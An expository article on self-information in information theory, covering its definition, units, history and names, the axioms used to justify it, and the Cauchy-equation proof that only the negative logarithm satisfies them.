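# Self-information: measuring the surprise of an event by the logarithm of its probability

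## The definition, its units and its names

The self-information of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. It can be read as a measure of how much an observer learns when the event occurs, or of how surprising the event is. An event that is certain to happen has a self-information of zero, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The quantity belongs to information theory, the mathematical study of communication that took shape in the 1940s, and is also called surprisal, information content or Shannon information. Textbooks often present the formula as the only one that meets a few simple requirements.

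### Probability, independence and logarithms

A probability is a number from 0 to 1. An impossible event has probability 0, a certain event has probability 1, and rolling a four on a fair die has probability 1/6. The probabilities that an event occurs and that it does not occur add up to 1.

Two events are independent when the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities:

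P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The idea of independent events, expressed in words, goes back at least to Abraham de Moivre's *The Doctrine of Chances*. MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (I)* quotes his 1738 definition, under which "the happening of one neither forwards nor obstructs the happening of the other". The rolls of two dice are the standard example.

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get that number, so log₂ 8 = 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(xy) = log x + log y. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, which is the only reason for the minus sign in what follows.

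### The definition at work

For an event A with probability P(A), the self-information is

I(A) = −log P(A) = log (1/P(A))

The two forms are equal, and choosing between them is a matter of taste. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability 1/2 each, so either result carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A four on a fair die carries log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits.

When a red die and a blue die are rolled, a four on the red and a two on the blue are independent events. The pair has probability 1/36, so its self-information is log₂ 36, about 5.17 bits, exactly twice the figure for one die. This property is called additivity, meaning that the information in two independent events together is the sum of the information in each. Here it follows from the definition, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

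Self-information depends on the reported event, which may leave out some of what happened. If a report says that one die shows a four and the other a two, but doesn't give their colours, two of the 36 combinations fit. The probability is then 1/18, and the self-information falls from 5.17 bits to 4.17, because the report omits the one bit that specifies which die shows which number. A report that the dice match carries 2.585 bits, and a report that they differ carries 0.26.

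Rare events have much higher self-information than common ones. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winning ticket, a given ticket wins with probability 1/1000, so learning that it won provides 9.97 bits. Learning that it lost, which has probability 999/1000, provides 0.0014 bits, roughly 6,900 times less.

A procedure in *The Transmission of Information* (Fano, 1949), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes a figure like 9.97 bits easier to grasp. Robert Fano lines up N equally likely objects, splits the row into two equal halves, and asks which half holds the chosen object. He then splits that half, and continues until one object is left. Each answer is a choice between two equally likely options, which is his unit of information. Eight objects take three splits and 1,024 take ten, so finding one object in a thousand should take slightly fewer than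 ten. A single search cannot take 9.97 steps, so Fano treats a long run of selections as one big selection, counts the steps for the whole run, and divides by the number of selections. This average approaches the logarithm of N even when N is not a power of two.

An event of probability 1 has self-information log 1 = 0, so an observer who was already certain of it learns nothing when it happens. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, but self-information grows without bound as the probability approaches 0, so by convention an event of probability 0 has infinite self-information. This convention is harmless for a die, since a seven never comes up. It matters more when the probability is someone's opinion, because a person can assign probability 0 to something that then happens. It also matters for continuous quantities. If a point falls uniformly at random on a line segment, every exact position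 has probability 0, yet the point lands somewhere. The definition is therefore best suited to events of positive probability.

### Units

Nothing so far requires base 2. Shannon wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded the field, that choosing a base amounts to choosing a unit. Converting from base a to base b multiplies every value by the same constant, log_b a, just as converting from inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54. Ratios stay the same, so if one event carries twice the information of another in bits, it does so in every other unit.

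Three units are in use. Base 2 gives the bit, the self-information of an event with probability 1/2. Base e (about 2.718), the base of natural logarithms and the convenient one for calculus, gives the nat, which corresponds to a probability of 1/e, or about 0.37. Base 10 gives the hartley, also called the dit, which corresponds to a probability of 1/10. The conversions are:

- 1 bit = 0.693 nats = 0.301 hartleys
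- 1 nat = 1.443 bits = 0.434 hartleys
- 1 hartley = 3.322 bits = 2.303 nats

| Event | Probability | Bits | Nats | Hartleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a fair coin | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.301 |
| A four on a fair die | 1/6 | 2.585 | 1.792 | 0.778 |
| A given result on two dice | 1/36 | 5.170 | 3.584 | 1.556 |
| A one-in-a-thousand event | 1/1000 | 9.966 | 6.908 | 3 |
| Its failure to occur | 999/1000 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |

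The word "bit" can be confusing because it means both a unit of information and a binary digit. Shannon, who credits the word to the statistician J. W. Tukey, introduces it as short for "binary digit". He gives the example of a relay or a flip-flop circuit, which has two stable positions and can store one bit, so N of them can store N bits. This describes the device's capacity, whereas the amount an observer learns by reading it depends on the probabilities. If a memory cell holds a 1 nine times in ten, reading a 1 yields 0.15 bits of information and reading a 0 yields 3.32, though the cell holds one binary digit either way. If the cell always holds a 1, reading it yields no information.

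In *This is IT*, a primer on Shannon's theory, Rioul (2018) suggests reading "bit" as "binary unit" when it means the unit of information, to distinguish it from a binary digit. He also notes that, for the same reason, the recommended name in the international system of units is the shannon. Few people use that name, and "bit" below always means the unit of information.

### Conditional self-information and the average

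Probabilities change as an observer learns things. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B once A has occurred, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Conditional self-information applies the same logarithm to it:

I(B | A) = −log P(B | A)

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability and taking logarithms gives a rule that holds for any two events that can occur together, independent or not:

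I(A and B) = I(A) + I(B | A)

The total self-information of a result is the same whether we learn it all at once or in stages. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and announces that the result is even. This has probability 1/2, so the announcement carries 1 bit. They then announce that the result is a four. Among the three even numbers, a four has probability 1/3, so the second announcement carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The total is about 2.585 bits, the same as if they had announced the four straight away.

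Conditioning on earlier events can raise or lower an event's self-information. The first card off a shuffled pack is an ace with probability 1/13, which gives 3.70 bits. If it is an ace, only three aces remain among the other 51 cards, so a second ace carries 4.09 bits. In written English, knowing the preceding text usually lowers the self-information of the next letter. Shannon takes the frequency of E as 0.12 and that of W as 0.02, so without the preceding text E carries about 3.06 bits and W about 5.64. An H is more probable after a T than without context, so it carries less information. Fano extends his measure to sequences of dependent choices by using the probability of each choice given all the earlier ones.

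Entropy is the average self-information of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

### Which probability

The probability in the formula can be a frequency, such as the share of a long run of throws in which a die shows six, or a degree of belief, such as a person's confidence that it will rain tomorrow. The calculation is the same either way, but the result describes the die in the first case and the person's state of knowledge in the second.

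Fano's report uses both readings. When he motivates the measure, probability means how likely the receiver considered a choice to be, and he remarks that a choice the receiver was almost sure of gives little information. Later, when he turns to building codes, it means the frequency one expects the choice to have in messages from a given source, which one estimates by counting in sample messages. The two readings agree for a well-informed receiver and a stable source, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a die is loaded so that it shows six half the time, and only one of two onlookers knows this. A six then carries 1 bit for her and 2.585 bits for the other, who thinks the die is fair, and both have applied the definition correctly.

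According to Fano, the receiver must also know what the possibilities are. He points out that saying "yes" to someone who has asked no question conveys no information, and neither does a code number without the code book. Self-information does not depend on meaning, so a misprint and a medical diagnosis that each have a probability of one in a thousand have the same self-information. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telegraph has to handle any message its users might choose.

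### History of the quantity and its names

Physicists used a closely related quantity decades before engineers did. In 1902 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs published a treatise on statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat through the motions of very many particles. Gibbs took the natural logarithm of the probability density of a system's state and called it the "index of probability". Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, quotes his remark that "the average index of probability with its sign reversed corresponds to entropy". Gibbs's index differs from self-information in its sign and in its use of a density over positions and momenta. Because this density has units, changing the units of time or energy adds a constant to the index. Self-information has no such constant, since the probability of an event has no units.

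In engineering, the idea starts with Ralph Hartley, who in 1928 measured the "amount of information" in a choice among M possibilities by log M. If the possibilities are equally likely, each has probability 1/M, and log M is the self-information of whichever one occurs. Hartley's measure is the special case in which all outcomes have the same self-information. Shannon's 1948 paper allowed unequal probabilities but focused on the average self-information, which he called entropy. As Rioul retells it, Shannon told the engineer Myron Tribus in 1961 that he had considered "information" but found the word overused, and that the mathematician John von Neumann talked him into "entropy". Asked about the story twenty years later, Shannon did not remember the advice. The word "information" already had a technical sense in statistics, which MacTutor traces to R. A. Fisher. In the 1920s, Fisher gave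 the name to a quantity that measures how precisely an unknown parameter can be estimated from data. Fisher's information differs from Shannon's, though both involve the logarithm of a probability.

In his report of March 1949, Fano explicitly states how much information a single outcome conveys. He first derives the average, then observes that it is the expected value of log₂(1/p), and concludes that selecting one particular choice with probability p conveys log₂(1/p). He calls this interpretation "fundamental". He does not claim priority, and says that Shannon and Norbert Wiener had already published most of his results.

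Edward W. Samson introduced the term "surprisal" in a 1951 report for the Air Force Cambridge Research Center, *Fundamental Natural Concepts of Information Theory*, which a journal of general semantics reprinted in 1953. Tribus used the term in his 1961 textbook on thermodynamics, one of its early appearances in physics. The name suits the quantity after an event has happened, but Rioul notes that the same number can be read as uncertainty beforehand.

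It is unclear who first wrote "self-information". The term most likely arose in the early 1950s, when, according to Rioul, "mutual information" entered the theory through Fano's seminars at MIT. The mutual information between two events A and B, I(A) − I(A | B), is the amount by which learning one of them lowers the self-information of the other. If B is A itself, the second term is zero, because an event is certain once it has occurred. This leaves I(A), the information that an event provides about itself, which explains the name. Some authors instead use "self-information" for the entropy of a whole set of outcomes, because averaging each outcome's mutual information with itself gives the entropy.

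## The axioms and what each one excludes

Textbooks often begin with axioms, which are properties that any measure of information ought to have, and then show that only the logarithm has all of them. Shannon did this in 1948 for average information. Woodward and Davies (1952), in *Information theory and inverse probability in telecommunication*, postulated that information is additive and then averaged to reach Shannon's definitions. Fano later derived the single-event quantities from four postulates of his own, as Finn and Lizier (2018) recount in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*.

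Lists of axioms vary from one author to the next. Scarlett (2022), in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #1*, gives a full one. Writing f(p) for the information carried by an event of probability p, where p is above 0 and at most 1, it comes to this:

1. Dependence on probability alone: events with the same probability carry the same information, so a single function f serves for all of them.
2. Non-negativity: f(p) ≥ 0.
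3. Zero for certainty: f(1) = 0.
4. Monotonicity: if p ≤ q, then f(p) ≥ f(q).
5. Continuity: a small change in p makes only a small change in f(p).
6. Additivity: f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), because two independent events with probabilities p and q have joint probability pq.

### The undemanding axioms

A sender who always transmits one of two long strings of digits could replace them with X and Y, and the receiver would learn just as much. Roughan (2013), in *Information Theory and Networks*, uses this example to argue that information should depend on the message's probability and cannot be a property of the message itself. This excludes counting symbols, the most obvious measure.

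Non-negativity reflects the idea that nobody can learn a negative amount from being told that an event happened. It excludes log₂ p, the logarithm without its minus sign, which gives −1 for a coin toss and −9.97 for a win in the thousand-ticket lottery. This function is continuous, additive and zero for a certain event, so those three axioms do not determine the sign.

An event with probability 1 must have zero self-information, because an observer who already knew it would happen learns nothing from it. This axiom excludes 1/p, which equals 1 when p = 1. Subtracting 1 gives a function that satisfies the axiom, 1/p − 1, so another axiom must exclude it.

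Roughan illustrates monotonicity with a pack of cards. A listener learns more from hearing that a card is an ace than from hearing that it is a spade, because aces are rarer. The axiom excludes −p log₂ p, which is one outcome's contribution to the entropy and is easy to mistake for the information in that outcome. This expression gives 0.5 for a coin toss and only about 0.01 for the lottery win, because multiplying by the win's small probability more than offsets the large logarithm.

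Continuity excludes functions that jump. Ozgur (2024), in *Lecture 2*, remarks that the surprise of an event should not change suddenly between a probability of 0.2 and one of 0.2001. This rules out −log₂ p rounded up to a whole number, which gives 2 at a probability of 0.25 and 3 at 0.2499. The motive is the least convincing so far, because the number of yes-or-no questions in a single search also has to jump from one whole number to another, and that isn't absurd. The argument for the logarithm doesn't need continuity as a separate assumption.

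### Additivity

Many functions meet all of these conditions, including 1 − p, 1/p − 1 and (log₂ p)². Each depends only on probability, is never negative, gives zero for a certain event, rises as probability falls, and varies continuously. Two tosses of a fair coin are enough to distinguish these three from −log₂ p. Each toss has probability 1/2, and a given pair of results has probability 1/4.

| Candidate | One toss | Sum of two separate tosses | Both tosses as one event | Added by a third toss |
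|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 1/p − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (log₂ p)² | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| −log₂ p | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The value of the whole equals the sum of the values of its parts only in the last row. Additivity therefore rules out every other row, and the case for the logarithm is about as strong as the case for additivity.

The usual argument for additivity appeals to intuition. *Information is surprise*, an article in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, asks readers to imagine hearing two unrelated facts, that the cat is black and that today is Monday. It argues that the total surprise is the sum of the two surprises. Roughan's example is that "ace" and "spade" together identify the ace of spades. Under the logarithm, the ace contributes 3.70 bits and the suit 2, which add up to 5.70, or log₂ 52. But these examples illustrate additivity more than they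 justify it. The *Plus* article itself shows that if 1/p measures surprise, the surprises of independent events multiply. Multiplication is an orderly rule too, and the cat example doesn't show why it is wrong. Ozgur admits that it is "not immediately obvious why we have the sum and not some other operation", and defends the axiom on the grounds that it proves useful later.

Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, two philosophers who wanted to measure the information in sentences, gave a better argument. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) considers a receiver who gets a series of independent sentences, each with probability 1/2. Under 1 − p, the first sentence provides 1/2, the second adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found this implausible, because the information a sentence adds should not depend on how many unrelated sentences came before it. They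 still kept 1 − p as a measure of a different sense of "information". The last column of the table extends their test to the other candidates. Successive tosses add 1, 2 and 4 under 1/p − 1, and 1, 3 and 5 under the squared logarithm. Under −log₂ p, every toss adds 1.

Put this way, additivity means that an event carries the same information whether or not the observer has just learned something irrelevant to it. This requirement is hard to give up, but the argument depends on using subtraction to find what a fair coin toss adds to the total. If we divided instead, 1/p would also meet the requirement, since each toss doubles it. So the axiom is partly a choice of scale, one on which amounts of information add, as lengths and weights do.

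### Axioms that follow from the others

The list is longer than it needs to be. Zero for certainty follows from additivity alone, given that f(1) is an ordinary finite number. Since 1 = 1 × 1,

f(1) = f(1 × 1) = f(1) + f(1)

and the only number equal to twice itself is zero.

Monotonicity follows from additivity and non-negativity together. Take any two probabilities, r smaller than p. Then r = pq, where q = r/p is itself a number between 0 and 1, and

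f(r) = f(p) + f(q) ≥ f(p)

because f(q) is not negative. The less probable event carries at least as much information. The implication also runs backwards: if f never falls as probability falls, and f(1) = 0, then f(p) is at least f(1) for every p, so it is never negative. An author who assumes additivity can list either axiom and leave out the other. Ozgur lists monotonicity and omits non-negativity, with no loss.

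Additivity and monotonicity also imply continuity, as Ozgur's own numbers illustrate. The ratio q of 0.2 to 0.2001 is about 0.9995, and by additivity f(0.2) exceeds f(0.2001) by exactly f(q). Multiplying 1,386 copies of q together gives slightly more than 1/2. An event with that probability carries 1,386 × f(q) by additivity, and no more than f(1/2) by monotonicity, so f(q) is at most f(1/2) divided by 1,386. If a coin toss carries 1 bit, the step from 0.2001 to 0.2 adds less than a thousandth of a bit. Moving the two probabilities closer together brings q closer to 1, so more copies can be multiplied before the product falls below 1/2. This makes the bound as small as we like, so f cannot jump anywhere.

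The remaining axioms are dependence on probability alone, non-negativity and additivity. The last two are both needed, because without additivity the axioms would again allow 1 − p, and without non-negativity they would again allow log₂ p and some wildly erratic functions.

If monotonicity allows ties, as it does in Scarlett's version, the function that gives every event the value zero also satisfies all six axioms. Ozgur and Roughan exclude this function by requiring f to fall strictly as p rises. Carnap and Bar-Hillel exclude it by assigning the value 1 to their simplest sentences, which have probability 1/2. This assignment also fixes the unit.

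### Events that depend on each other

The additivity axiom is stated for independent events, but it also applies to dependent ones, because the equation f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) holds for any two numbers in the range. Setting p = P(A) and q = P(B | A) gives the chain rule, I(A and B) = I(A) + I(B | A), which is the rule already given for learning a result in stages. This step relies on the axiom that information depends only on probability, so that f gives a conditional probability of 1/4 the same value as any other probability of 1/4. Carnap and Bar-Hillel instead define the information that one sentence adds to another as the information in both minus the information in the one already known. They then prove that under the logarithmic measure this difference is the negative logarithm of a conditional probability.

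When two events are dependent, the information in both together can be less than the sum of their separate amounts. For example, if A guarantees B, then B adds no information after A. Some introductions conclude that the joint information can never exceed the sum, a property called subadditivity. Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, includes it among the axioms for single events, with equality only when the events are independent. Effenberger motivates the axiom by comparison with newspapers, where two articles on unrelated subjects provide the information in both, but articles on related subjects usually repeat some of it.

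For single events, the self-information of two events occurring together can exceed the sum of their separate self-informations. Roll a fair eight-sided die, let A be the event that it shows 1, 2, 3 or 4, and let B be the event that it shows 4, 5, 6 or 7. Each has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit. Both occur only if the die shows a 4, which has probability 1/8 and carries 3 bits, one more than the sum for A and B. By the chain rule, the extra bit comes from the conditional probability of B. Once A has occurred, only one of the four remaining numbers makes B true, so B carries 2 bits instead of 1.

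Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave a more extreme case in 1952, with 64 equally likely possibilities and two sentences that each leave 32 open. Each sentence carries 1 bit, but the two sets of 32 share only one member, so the pair carries 6 bits. They conceded that this looks odd but explained that it is reasonable, because each sentence alone leaves half the possibilities open and the two together leave only one. For this reason they had declined to require subadditivity, although doing without it "might perhaps look so implausible".

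The newspaper comparison fails because some events tend to exclude each other. Effenberger mentions snow in summer, and a report of that carries more information than the total from separate reports of snow and of summer. The primer also contains a numerical counterexample to its own axiom. Event A has probability 0.3, event B has probability 0.55, and both occur together with probability 0.05. The four possible results are as follows, where the sum of the parts is the information in A's outcome plus the information in B's outcome.

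| Result | Probability | Sum of the parts (bits) | Whole (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.05 | 2.60 | 4.32 |
| A without B | 0.25 | 2.89 | 2.00 |
| B without A | 0.50 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1.87 | 1.68 |

In two of the four rows, the whole exceeds the parts. Effenberger calculates the gap for the first row but reports it as +1.7 bits of shared information instead of −1.7, because the formula has a stray minus sign. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) shows that the pattern in the rows is general. Whenever two events are dependent, the gap has one sign for "both" and "neither" and the opposite sign for the two mixed results.

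The mistake also makes the axioms inconsistent. By additivity, an event of probability 1/8 carries three times the information of a coin toss, since 1/8 = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. But subadditivity, applied to the eight-sided die, implies that it carries at most twice the information of a coin toss. Both can hold only if a coin toss carries no information, and then additivity and monotonicity imply that no event carries any. Even then the axioms fail, because the information of dependent events would also add up exactly. Requiring additivity only for independent events and using the chain rule for the rest fixes the problem.

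Subadditivity does hold for averages, as the bottom row of the table illustrates. The whole exceeds the sum of its parts only for results that occur less often than they would if the events were independent, so these results weigh less in the average. Finn and Lizier (2019) illustrate this in *Generalised Measures of Multivariate Information Content*. Alice sees one result, Bob sees another, and Johnny sees both and knows how they are related. Indiana hears from Alice and Bob, assumes that their observations are independent, and adds the two amounts of information. On average she overestimates how much she has, but on a particular occasion Johnny may have more than her total. The only guarantee for every occasion is that the whole carries at least as much information as the larger of its parts. There is no upper limit, because two events of probability 1/2 can have an arbitrarily small probability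 of occurring together.

The sum of the two events' self-informations minus the self-information of both occurring together is their mutual information, which can be negative even though self-information cannot. A negative value means that learning B made A less probable, and so more surprising when it occurred. Finn and Lizier call B "misinformative" about A in such a case. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a related case, in which one outcome leaves an observer less sure about a whole variable. Suppose a machine's light is always green, except that a rare fault makes it green or red at random. An observer who learns that the fault has occurred goes from being nearly certain of the colour to having no idea. Negative values contradict what the paper calls "our naive notion of information content", but they are consistent with the axioms, because non-negativity applies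 to the information an event gives about itself, which is high for the rare fault.

### What dependence on probability leaves out

All of these arguments assume that an event's self-information is a function f(p) of its probability alone. *Modern Methods in Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* states this assumption explicitly. The other axioms don't imply it. Someone who has bet on the red die but not the blue one might count information about the red die double. A four on the red die then carries 5.17 units and a four on the blue die 2.585, and the total for both dice is still the sum of the two. This measure is never negative and gives zero for certain events, but it assigns different values to events of equal probability.

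Scarlett excludes such weights for convenience, because importance is "usually too subjective to quantify". The drawback is that self-information ignores how much an event matters. *Plus* compares "The Sun will rise tomorrow" with "The world will end tomorrow", which a word count would treat as equal. Probability separates them, but only because the second is far less likely.

Meaning is a harder case. In a comment on the *Plus* article, Aaron Sloman objects that Shannon's quantity is very different from the much older idea of information as the content of what someone says. He calls this "Austen information" because Jane Austen used the word that way in her novels. Carnap and Bar-Hillel tried to build a theory of this older idea, and their result defends the axiom better than the appeal to subjectivity does. They distinguish the information in a sentence, which is the set of possible states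 of the world it rules out, from the amount of that information. In their example, a census records whether each of three inhabitants is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible results. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves 4 of them open, so if all 64 are equally likely, it carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The same statement about b and c also carries 4 bits, but it conveys different information because it rules out a different set of results. The amount of information therefore depends only on the probability of the states a sentence leaves open, although its meaning determines which states those are. Sloman's objection still applies to anyone who mistakes the amount for the content.

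Self-information also doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel hold that a false sentence can be highly informative if it says a lot, so a false report that a particular lottery ticket has won carries as many bits as a true one. A self-contradiction has infinite information because it rules out every possibility. They write that "it is too informative to be true".

Mathematical truths are at the other extreme. The sentence "17 × 19 = 323" rules out nothing, has probability 1, and so carries no information, although plenty of people would learn something from it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept that such a sentence can reasonably be called informative, but their measure is for an "ideal" receiver who has a perfect memory and knows every logical consequence of what they know. Ordinary probability theory builds in the same idealisation by giving every logical truth a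 probability of 1, so any measure that depends only on probability has it too.

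## Why only the logarithm satisfies the axioms

The proof that only the logarithm satisfies the axioms consists mostly of solving the additivity equation, f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Hartley solved a version of it in 1928 by counting possible messages, without using probabilities.

### Hartley's argument for equally likely messages

The abstract of Hartley's *Transmission of Information* (1928) announces a measure based on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". The derivation itself, which leolca (2010), in *Quantitative Expression for Information*, reprints, starts with an operator who makes n selections in a row, each from s symbols. The operator can send sⁿ different sequences. Hartley first considered using sⁿ itself as the amount of information, but rejected it because each selection would then add more than the one before. With two symbols, the third selection would add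 4 and the eleventh would add 1,024. He granted that conversation sometimes works this way, since a "yes" or "no" at the end of a long discussion can matter a great deal. But a telegraph finds one ten-word message no harder to send than the last. He therefore "arbitrarily" made the information H proportional to the number of selections:

H = Kn

The constant K is the information per selection, and it depends on s. To find out how, Hartley compared two systems that can send the same number of different sequences, so that s₁ⁿ¹ = s₂ⁿ² (the first system makes n₁ selections from s₁ symbols, the second n₂ from s₂). He required the two to carry equal information:

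K₁n₁ = K₂n₂

Taking logarithms of the condition on the sequences gives n₁ log s₁ = n₂ log s₂. Dividing one equation by the other gives

K₁/log s₁ = K₂/log s₂

The ratio K / log s has to be the same for every system, so K is a fixed multiple of log s. We can choose the base of the logarithm to make this multiple 1, which gives H = n log s, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences.

In an example from Plus' *Information*, four selections from two symbols and two selections from four symbols both allow 16 sequences, so each selection from four symbols must carry twice as much information as each selection from two. Hartley's own example was the Baudot telegraph, which sends every character as five two-valued symbols. There are 32 such characters, and since log 32 = 5 log 2, a character carries the same amount of information whether we count it as one selection or as five.

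The argument has a gap, though, because Hartley's condition never relates a two-symbol system to a three-symbol one. No power of 2 equals a power of 3, since the first is even and the second is odd, so K could be 1 for both systems without violating the condition. The logarithm is the only function that satisfies Hartley's two rules only if n can take fractional values, as an average number of selections can. Plus asserts the result without this requirement.

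Another way to close the gap is to require that a system with more possible sequences never carries less information. Three selections from two symbols allow 8 sequences and two selections from three symbols allow 9, so K for three symbols must be at least 1.5 times K for two. Comparing higher powers of 2 and 3 narrows the range of possible values for this ratio. The general proof uses the same kind of comparison.

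### From additivity to Cauchy's equation

The general equation, f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), applies to all probabilities p and q above 0 and up to 1. Zero is excluded because if f(0) were finite, then f(0) = f(0 × q) = f(0) + f(q), which would make f(q) zero for every q. *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (Aczél, 1984) likewise recommends excluding zero probabilities when −log p measures the information from a single event.

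The first step is a change of variable. Every probability in the range equals e^(−x) for exactly one number x, which is zero or positive. Certainty corresponds to x = 0, and rarer events have larger x. Write g(x) for f(e^(−x)). Since e^(−x) × e^(−y) = e^(−(x+y)), the additivity axiom becomes

g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, where "functional" means that the unknown is a function. Augustin-Louis Cauchy solved it in 1821 for continuous functions. Reem (2010), in *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it*, traces less rigorous uses back to Legendre's 1794 work on the areas of rectangles and to Gauss in 1809. The substitution relabels the probabilities and leaves f unknown, so it does not assume the answer.

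The obvious solutions are g(x) = cx for some constant c. To see whether there are others, start with whole-number multiples. Setting y = x gives g(2x) = 2g(x), adding another x gives g(3x) = 3g(x), and in general

g(nx) = n g(x)

Since x is the sum of m copies of x/m, we have g(x) = m g(x/m), so g(x/m) = g(x)/m. Combining this with g(nx) = n g(x) gives g((n/m)x) = (n/m) g(x). Setting x = 1 and writing c for g(1), we get g(q) = cq for every positive fraction q.

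The whole-number rule means that ten independent events of probability p together carry information 10 f(p). The fraction rule means that an event whose probability is the square root of 1/2, about 0.7071, carries half as much information as a fair coin toss, because two such independent events have a joint probability of 1/2.

Monotonicity extends this result from fractions to irrational numbers such as √2. It is either an axiom or, as shown earlier, a consequence of additivity and non-negativity. Since x rises as probability falls, g never decreases as x rises. The number √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so g(√2) lies between 1.41c and 1.42c. It also lies between 1.414c and 1.415c, and so on through ever closer pairs of fractions. The only number inside all these ranges is c√2. The same argument works for any other irrational x, so g(x) = cx for every x.

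Translating back, x = −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, so

f(p) = −c ln p

Because f is non-negative, c cannot be negative, and c = 0 makes f zero everywhere. Setting f(1/2) = 1 excludes that case and makes c equal to 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, so f(p) = −log₂ p.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book on measures of diversity, uses the same substitution and also solves related equations. One of these, f(pq) = f(p)f(q), would apply if the information in independent events multiplied instead of adding. Its regular solutions are powers of p, such as 1/p.

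In *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), Rényi applied the equation directly to a single event. He allowed "incomplete" distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1, so a single probability p counts as a distribution. He required the information to be additive, continuous for p above 0, and equal to 1 at p = 1/2, and concluded that it is log₂(1/p). Later in the paper, he reached the same formula by assuming monotonicity instead of continuity. Aczél, who wrote a standard book on the subject with Zoltán Daróczy in 1975, judged that Rényi had made "a good case" for reading −log p as the information an event yields.

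### The proof in numbers

The argument also works with multiplication alone, without e or any logarithm. Suppose f satisfies additivity and monotonicity, a coin toss carries 1 bit, and we want the information in an event of probability 0.3.

An event of probability 0.3 is less probable than one head and more probable than two heads in a row, so monotonicity puts f(0.3) between f(1/2) = 1 and f(1/4) = 2. Ten independent events of probability 0.3 have a joint probability of about 0.0000059, which lies between the probabilities of seventeen heads in a row (0.0000076) and eighteen (0.0000038). The total self-information of the ten events is 10 f(0.3) by additivity and between 17 and 18 by monotonicity, so f(0.3) is between 1.7 and 1.8.

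| Events of probability 0.3 | Less probable than | More probable than | Range for f(0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 head | 2 heads | 1 to 2 |
| 10 | 17 heads | 18 heads | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 173 heads | 174 heads | 1.73 to 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 1,736 heads | 1,737 heads | 1.736 to 1.737 |

With r repetitions the range has width 1/r, so we can make it as narrow as we like by increasing r. The function −log₂ p satisfies the same two axioms and gives a coin toss 1 bit, so its value at 0.3 also lies in each of these ranges. Two numbers that share a range of width 1/r for every r must be equal, so f(0.3) = −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.737.

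### What a regularity condition does

Additivity and the value of g(1) determine g at every fraction, but not at irrational numbers such as √2. A regularity condition is a mild assumption that determines the remaining values and so excludes erratic solutions. Monotonicity is one, and Reem lists many others found since Cauchy. Together with additivity, each implies that g(x) = cx.

Cauchy's own condition was continuity. A continuous function that equals cx at every fraction must equal cx everywhere, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to any number. But continuity at a single point is enough. For any points x and y and any small step t,

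g(y + t) − g(y) = g(t) = g(x + t) − g(x)

A step of a given size changes g by the same amount wherever it starts, so if the change shrinks to zero as the step does at one point, it does so at every point. A measure of information that is continuous at probability 0.5 is therefore also continuous at 0.2.

Gaston Darboux showed that g(x) = cx follows if g stays between two limits on some interval, however short. Let h(x) = g(x) − cx. This function is also additive, and it is zero at every fraction, so moving x by a fraction leaves h(x) unchanged. If g has limits on some interval, so does h, and since a fractional shift can bring any large enough x into that interval, the same limits on h apply to all of those x. But h(nx) = n h(x) for every whole number n, so if h(x) were nonzero for some x, h(nx) would eventually pass those limits as n grew. So h is zero everywhere, and g(x) = cx.

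A limit on one side is enough. Suppose h never falls below some lower limit but is positive at x. Choose a fraction q larger than x. Then h(q − x) = −h(x), which is negative, so its multiples eventually fall below the limit. The axiom of non-negativity therefore does more than exclude negative information. It sets a lower limit of zero, and any lower limit, together with additivity, forces the logarithm.

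Measurability is an even weaker condition. A function is measurable if, for any range of values, the set of points where its value falls in that range has a well-defined total length, under a definition of length that covers even very scattered sets. *Entropy and Diversity* notes that every function for which anyone has written an explicit formula is measurable. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1913 that every measurable additive function is linear.

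The book follows a later proof by Stefan Banach. A theorem of Nikolai Lusin implies that a measurable function is continuous when restricted to some closed set V that covers more than two-thirds of the interval from 0 to 1. If V is shifted by a small amount x, less than 1/3, the original and the shifted copy both lie in an interval of length 4/3. Each has total length greater than 2/3, so they overlap, and there is a point y for which y and x + y are both in V. Since these points are close together, g(x + y) − g(y) is small, and by additivity this difference is g(x). So g(x) is small whenever x is small enough, which makes g continuous at zero and therefore everywhere.

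### Solutions without a regularity condition

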